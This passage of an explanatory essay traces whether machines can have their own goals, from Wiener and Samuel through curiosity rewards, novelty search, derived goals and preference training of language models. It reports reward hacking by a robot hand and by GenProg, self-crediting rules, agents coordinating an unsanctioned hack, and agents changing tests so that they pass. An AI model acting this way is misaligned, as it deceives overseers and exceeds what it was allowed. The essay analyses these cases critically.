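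The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures the component skills an agent would need for this. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on these tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It still judged an agent unlikely to succeed in the real world.

The two findings are compatible because an agent must complete a series of steps to replicate. Suppose replication takes ten steps and an agent has an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. Real agents can sometimes retry a failed step, which improves their chances, but real companies have defences that a test may leave out.

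This reassurance may not last long. By the same calculation, if the chance of success at each step rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6 to about 60 per cent. The institute's figures also predate every model released in 2026.

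## Wiener, Samuel and whether a machine can have goals of its own

Every worm and virus in the previous section did a job that a person had written into it, even when the results surprised its author. People already disagreed in 1960 about whether this must always be so. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*, he warned that a fast machine may pursue the purpose people gave it even when they wanted something else. Four months later, in the same journal, Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine has no intentions except those its programmers supply.

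### A machine that beats its programmer

Wiener argued, against popular opinion, that a machine can produce things people did not put into it, and that people therefore cannot always step in and change what it does. His main example was IBM's checkers program, which Samuel had written.

A simple checkers program gives each possible move a score. It adds up factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best separate wins from losses. Suppose it has been counting an extra piece as three points and an extra possible move as one. If the more mobile side usually won those games, even when a piece behind, the program raises the second weight. It will then give up pieces it would have kept before, although nobody told it to.

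Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, game-playing machines that learn could beat the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because most of them used the same strategy from the first move to the last. He worried that designers lose track of why a learning machine does what it does, and that the machine may finish its task before they work it out.

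An off switch doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he gets no information about his body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

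His most serious example was nuclear war. A learning machine would have to train on a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The danger of acting too fast to correct a mistake was real at the time. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that a president who had sent bombers had two or three hours to call them back, whereas he had to decide on a missile launch within minutes and could not reverse it.

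Wiener concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's answer. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

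On this view, the checkers program is not a counterexample, because Samuel chose the aim of winning and the procedure for adjusting the weights, even though he did not choose the final weights.

Samuel kept to this position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that Wiener, who had died in 1964, had developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and that these fears had proved largely unjustified.

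The same comments quote a 1952 paper in which Wiener was much calmer. He wrote that the danger of machines came from their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. Samuel made a similar point eight years later. Wiener could have kept his earlier view and still given his 1960 warning, because the bottle factory and the war machine can do harm without a will of their own.

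### Where a goal comes from and what follows from it

Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because Samuel's claim is about where a machine's goals come from and Wiener's is about what happens when people give it the wrong one. GenProg, for example, "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list. People had supplied all of its inputs, which were the tests, the program and the rules for editing it, and the result was still useless to them.

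The phrase "subsidiary intentions" is a problem for Samuel. Lenat wrote the rules that led EURISKO to produce H59, a rule that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries, so by Samuel's definition H59's behavior was one of Lenat's subsidiary intentions. But Lenat did not intend it, and he stopped it when he found out. If the phrase covers every consequence of a programmer's rules, even those the programmer would have forbidden, Samuel's claim is true of almost any program and gives no reason to feel safe.

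Wiener's warning has a weakness too, because it applies only if people have described their purpose incompletely and can't intervene in time. The bottle factory is a poor example of the second condition, since unsold bottles pile up slowly and in plain sight, and an owner who counted the stock every month would notice. Shoch and Hupp's runaway worm crashed about 100 computers, but their stop message worked and nothing worse happened. The argument is much stronger for missiles, where people may have no time to intervene.

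Samuel also leaves out a third possibility besides magic and an illusory will. Many philosophers hold that a person's will can be real even if earlier causes, such as biology and upbringing, fully explain it. If they are right, a machine's goal could be its own even though a programmer caused it. It may be more useful to ask what the machine can do with the goal. The checkers program could choose moves to help it win, but it could not question the aim of winning or exchange it for another, so it had a goal of its own only in a very limited sense.

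### Curiosity as a reward for saved bits

Some researchers have tried to build systems that find things to work on without being given a task. AM's measures of interest were an early attempt. Schmidhuber, the designer of the Gödel machine, has worked since 1990 on the simpler idea of rewarding a system for learning.

His 1990 version rewarded prediction errors, so the system would look for situations it could not predict. But random noise on a screen is never predictable, so a system with this reward could watch it forever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead.

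Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses the idea in terms of compression, which means describing data in fewer bits by using its regularities. Newton's law of gravity, for example, compresses a long record of falling apples, because anyone who knows the law can calculate most of the record. Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs to encode it. The data is interesting while this number is still falling:

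$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}$$

Here $D$ is the data and $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$. $B$ is the beauty of the data for that observer, and $I$, its interestingness, is the rate at which $B$ rises. For a computer that learns in separate steps, the reward for one step is the number of bits it saves on the same data:

$$\text{reward} = L_{\text{before}}(D) - L_{\text{after}}(D),$$

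where $L$ is the length of the compressed data before and after the step. With made-up numbers, this works out as follows:

| What the system observes | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern it has just worked out | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| The same pattern later | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Darkness is boring because there is nothing left to learn from it, and noise because there never was anything to learn. A second program uses these rewards to learn which actions are likely to be rewarded. If it works well, it leads the system to things that the system can't yet compress but could learn to compress.

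Schmidhuber recommends building in curiosity alongside outside goals, because outside rewards are often too rare to give a system much guidance. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and openly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

A self-programming system could exploit this reward if it could edit its own compressor. If the reward counted only improvements, the system could ruin the compressor, repair it and collect the 980 points again. This trick fails if the reward also subtracts points for losses at the same rate, because the loss and the gain then cancel out. But the system could still go on inventing puzzles that are new enough to teach it something and easy enough to solve, even if the answers are of no use to anyone. Researchers are still examining how well present interest predicts later progress, as in *Interestingness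 as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026).

### The robot that was rewarded for ending up somewhere new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, tried a measure that doesn't require learning progress. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit, and each attempt lasted a fixed time.

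They compared two ways of selecting networks. The ordinary one favoured robots that finished close to the exit. The other, novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where other robots had finished. It gave a robot that ended at point $x$ the score

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

which is its average distance from the $k$ nearest end points $\mu_i$ among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones.

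The harder of their two mazes had dead ends that were close to the exit but separated from it by a wall. When robots are scored on closeness to the exit, a robot stuck in such a dead end scores high, and its descendants score lower if they turn back and start on the right route. Under novelty search, the first robot to reach the dead end also scores well, but the fiftieth scores almost nothing because many others have already finished there, so robots that go elsewhere have an advantage.

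Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selection for closeness to the exit solved it in 3, and selecting parents at random solved it in 4, so knowing the robot's distance from the exit didn't help in this maze. Novelty search and selection for closeness both worked in the easier maze, but selection for closeness needed about three times as many attempts.

These results depend on the maze. Its walls limited where a robot could finish, so a search for new places was bound to cover most of them, including the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off in new directions outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, hardly better than the 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

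The same problem is worse for programs. If we describe a program's behaviour by its yes-or-no answers to ten test inputs, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible behaviours, and a search for new ones could try them all. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ possible behaviours, so a program can always be new without being any closer to useful.

### Goals derived from other goals

The first section's definition of self-programming comes from a 2012 paper by Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel, Pei Wang and others. In their approach, a system starts with a few goals from its designers and works out further ones as it learns about its surroundings.

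It does so by reasoning backwards. Suppose a robot's goal is a full battery, and it has learned that its battery charges at the dock. Being at the dock becomes a new goal. The robot has also learned that it can reach the dock only through a door, so an open door becomes a goal too. If it later finds out that a button opens the door, pressing the button becomes another. The chain ends at an action that the robot can carry out immediately. The robot can then store the whole sequence as a program for charging its battery, much as the doubling machine stored two instructions as a new one.

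The designers never mentioned doors or buttons, so the robot has acquired goals that nobody gave it. These goals are also what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, since the robot derived them from the goal and rules it was given.

A derived goal serves the original goal only if every belief in the chain is true. If there are five beliefs and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent.

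In Wang's reasoning system, NARS, a derived goal also becomes independent of the goal it came from. Wang designed NARS to work with too little time and knowledge, so it can't keep checking every goal against its origins. The robot might therefore keep trying to hold the door open after its battery is full, and work against anyone who wants the door shut. Wang compares this to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in people, as when someone who began saving money to buy a house keeps saving for its own sake.

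Wiener saw a related conflict in slavery. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Derived goals might cause this conflict even in a system with no wish for freedom. The better a system is at working out what its goal requires, the more requirements it will find, and some of them may get in people's way.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes AERA, a prototype built by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues. AERA learned to take part in a spoken interview by watching people hold interviews. They say it improves itself "within the boundaries imposed by its designers", and those boundaries include its top-level goals.

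### The measure that somebody chose

Every one of these systems starts with a purpose. Schmidhuber chose to reward saved bits, Lehman and Stanley chose to compare end points, and AERA's designers chose its top-level goals. A critic can fairly object that they only replaced a stated goal with a measure of interest, which takes as much care to choose as any other goal. If Lehman and Stanley had compared the robots' average speed instead of their end points, a robot that drove in circles at an unusual speed would have counted as a discovery. They knew that the task was to get somewhere, and they used that knowledge when they chose their measure.

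They reply that a measure of interest can find stepping stones that a fixed goal misses, because a stepping stone leads to the goal without resembling it. Stanley's favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. He bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, which nobody looking for a car would have chosen.

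Picbreeder is weaker evidence than the maze, because people made the selections according to their own taste. But other systems support the same conclusion. In Avida, one line of programs reached its hardest operation through a mutation that had halved its rate of reproduction, and the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine kept weak agents whose descendants did well.

The reply seems right about searching, but it doesn't remove the need for a stated goal. Lehman and Stanley had stopped using the goal to guide the search, but they still used it to recognise success, ending a run when a robot reached the exit. Koza had tens of thousands of circuit designs that no expert had time to review. A system that produces only interesting programs would leave its users with the same problem, because they would still have to decide which ones are worth keeping.

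### Instructions, tests and trained preferences

People who use language models to write code now state their purpose mostly in ordinary language. This works far better than the early history of the field would suggest. The theorem provers needed a formal condition to rule out the empty list as a sorted version of every list. A person who asks a language model to sort some customers by age doesn't have to specify that the result must include all of them, because the model has learned from a great deal of human code and text what people usually mean by sorting.

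An instruction in ordinary language leaves out most of what a full specification would contain, and the model fills the gaps from its training. The result is a guess about what people usually want, which may be wrong for a user who wants something unusual or has not yet decided. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) argues that programming starts with forming an intention, before anyone specifies the behaviour. If the user skips that step, the model will still produce a program, based on its most typical answer rather than on a decision by the user.

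Many projects use both main methods, stating the program's purpose in an instruction and checking some of its behavior with tests.

The companies that make the models also train them on people's preferences. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second neural network learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

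$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when they differ by two points. The company then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

This is useful for qualities that people can recognise but can't define, such as clear code. But people can reward only what they notice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human choices between short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

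| Method | What people supply | How the rest gets decided | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A description in ordinary language | By the model's training | A sensible reading that the user did not mean |
| Tests | Inputs and correct outputs | By whatever passes | A program that is right only on the tests |
| Trained preferences | Choices between answers | By a learned score | An answer that only looks good |

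Companies also use tests during training, rewarding a model whenever its program passes. Learning how the scorer works would be an obvious derived goal for a system trained to get high scores. Agents can also take steps that nobody approved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company, Hugging Face, over several days.

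Samuel could write of "the programmer" because he had set the checkers program's aim himself. A coding agent gets its instruction from a user, its tests from a project's developers and its preferences from a company that trained it on many people's choices. Taddeo and Floridi (2018), who trace the ethical debate about AI as a new kind of agency back to Wiener and Samuel, call this distributed agency because many people and machines together produce the effects. They favour holding everyone involved responsible, whatever each intended.

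The sources can also conflict. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and make all the tests pass, and one of the tests is wrong. The agent can't do both properly. It may break the program to pass the test, change the test, or tell the user about the problem. The instruction doesn't specify which of these to do, so the choice depends largely on the agent's training, which the user had no part in.
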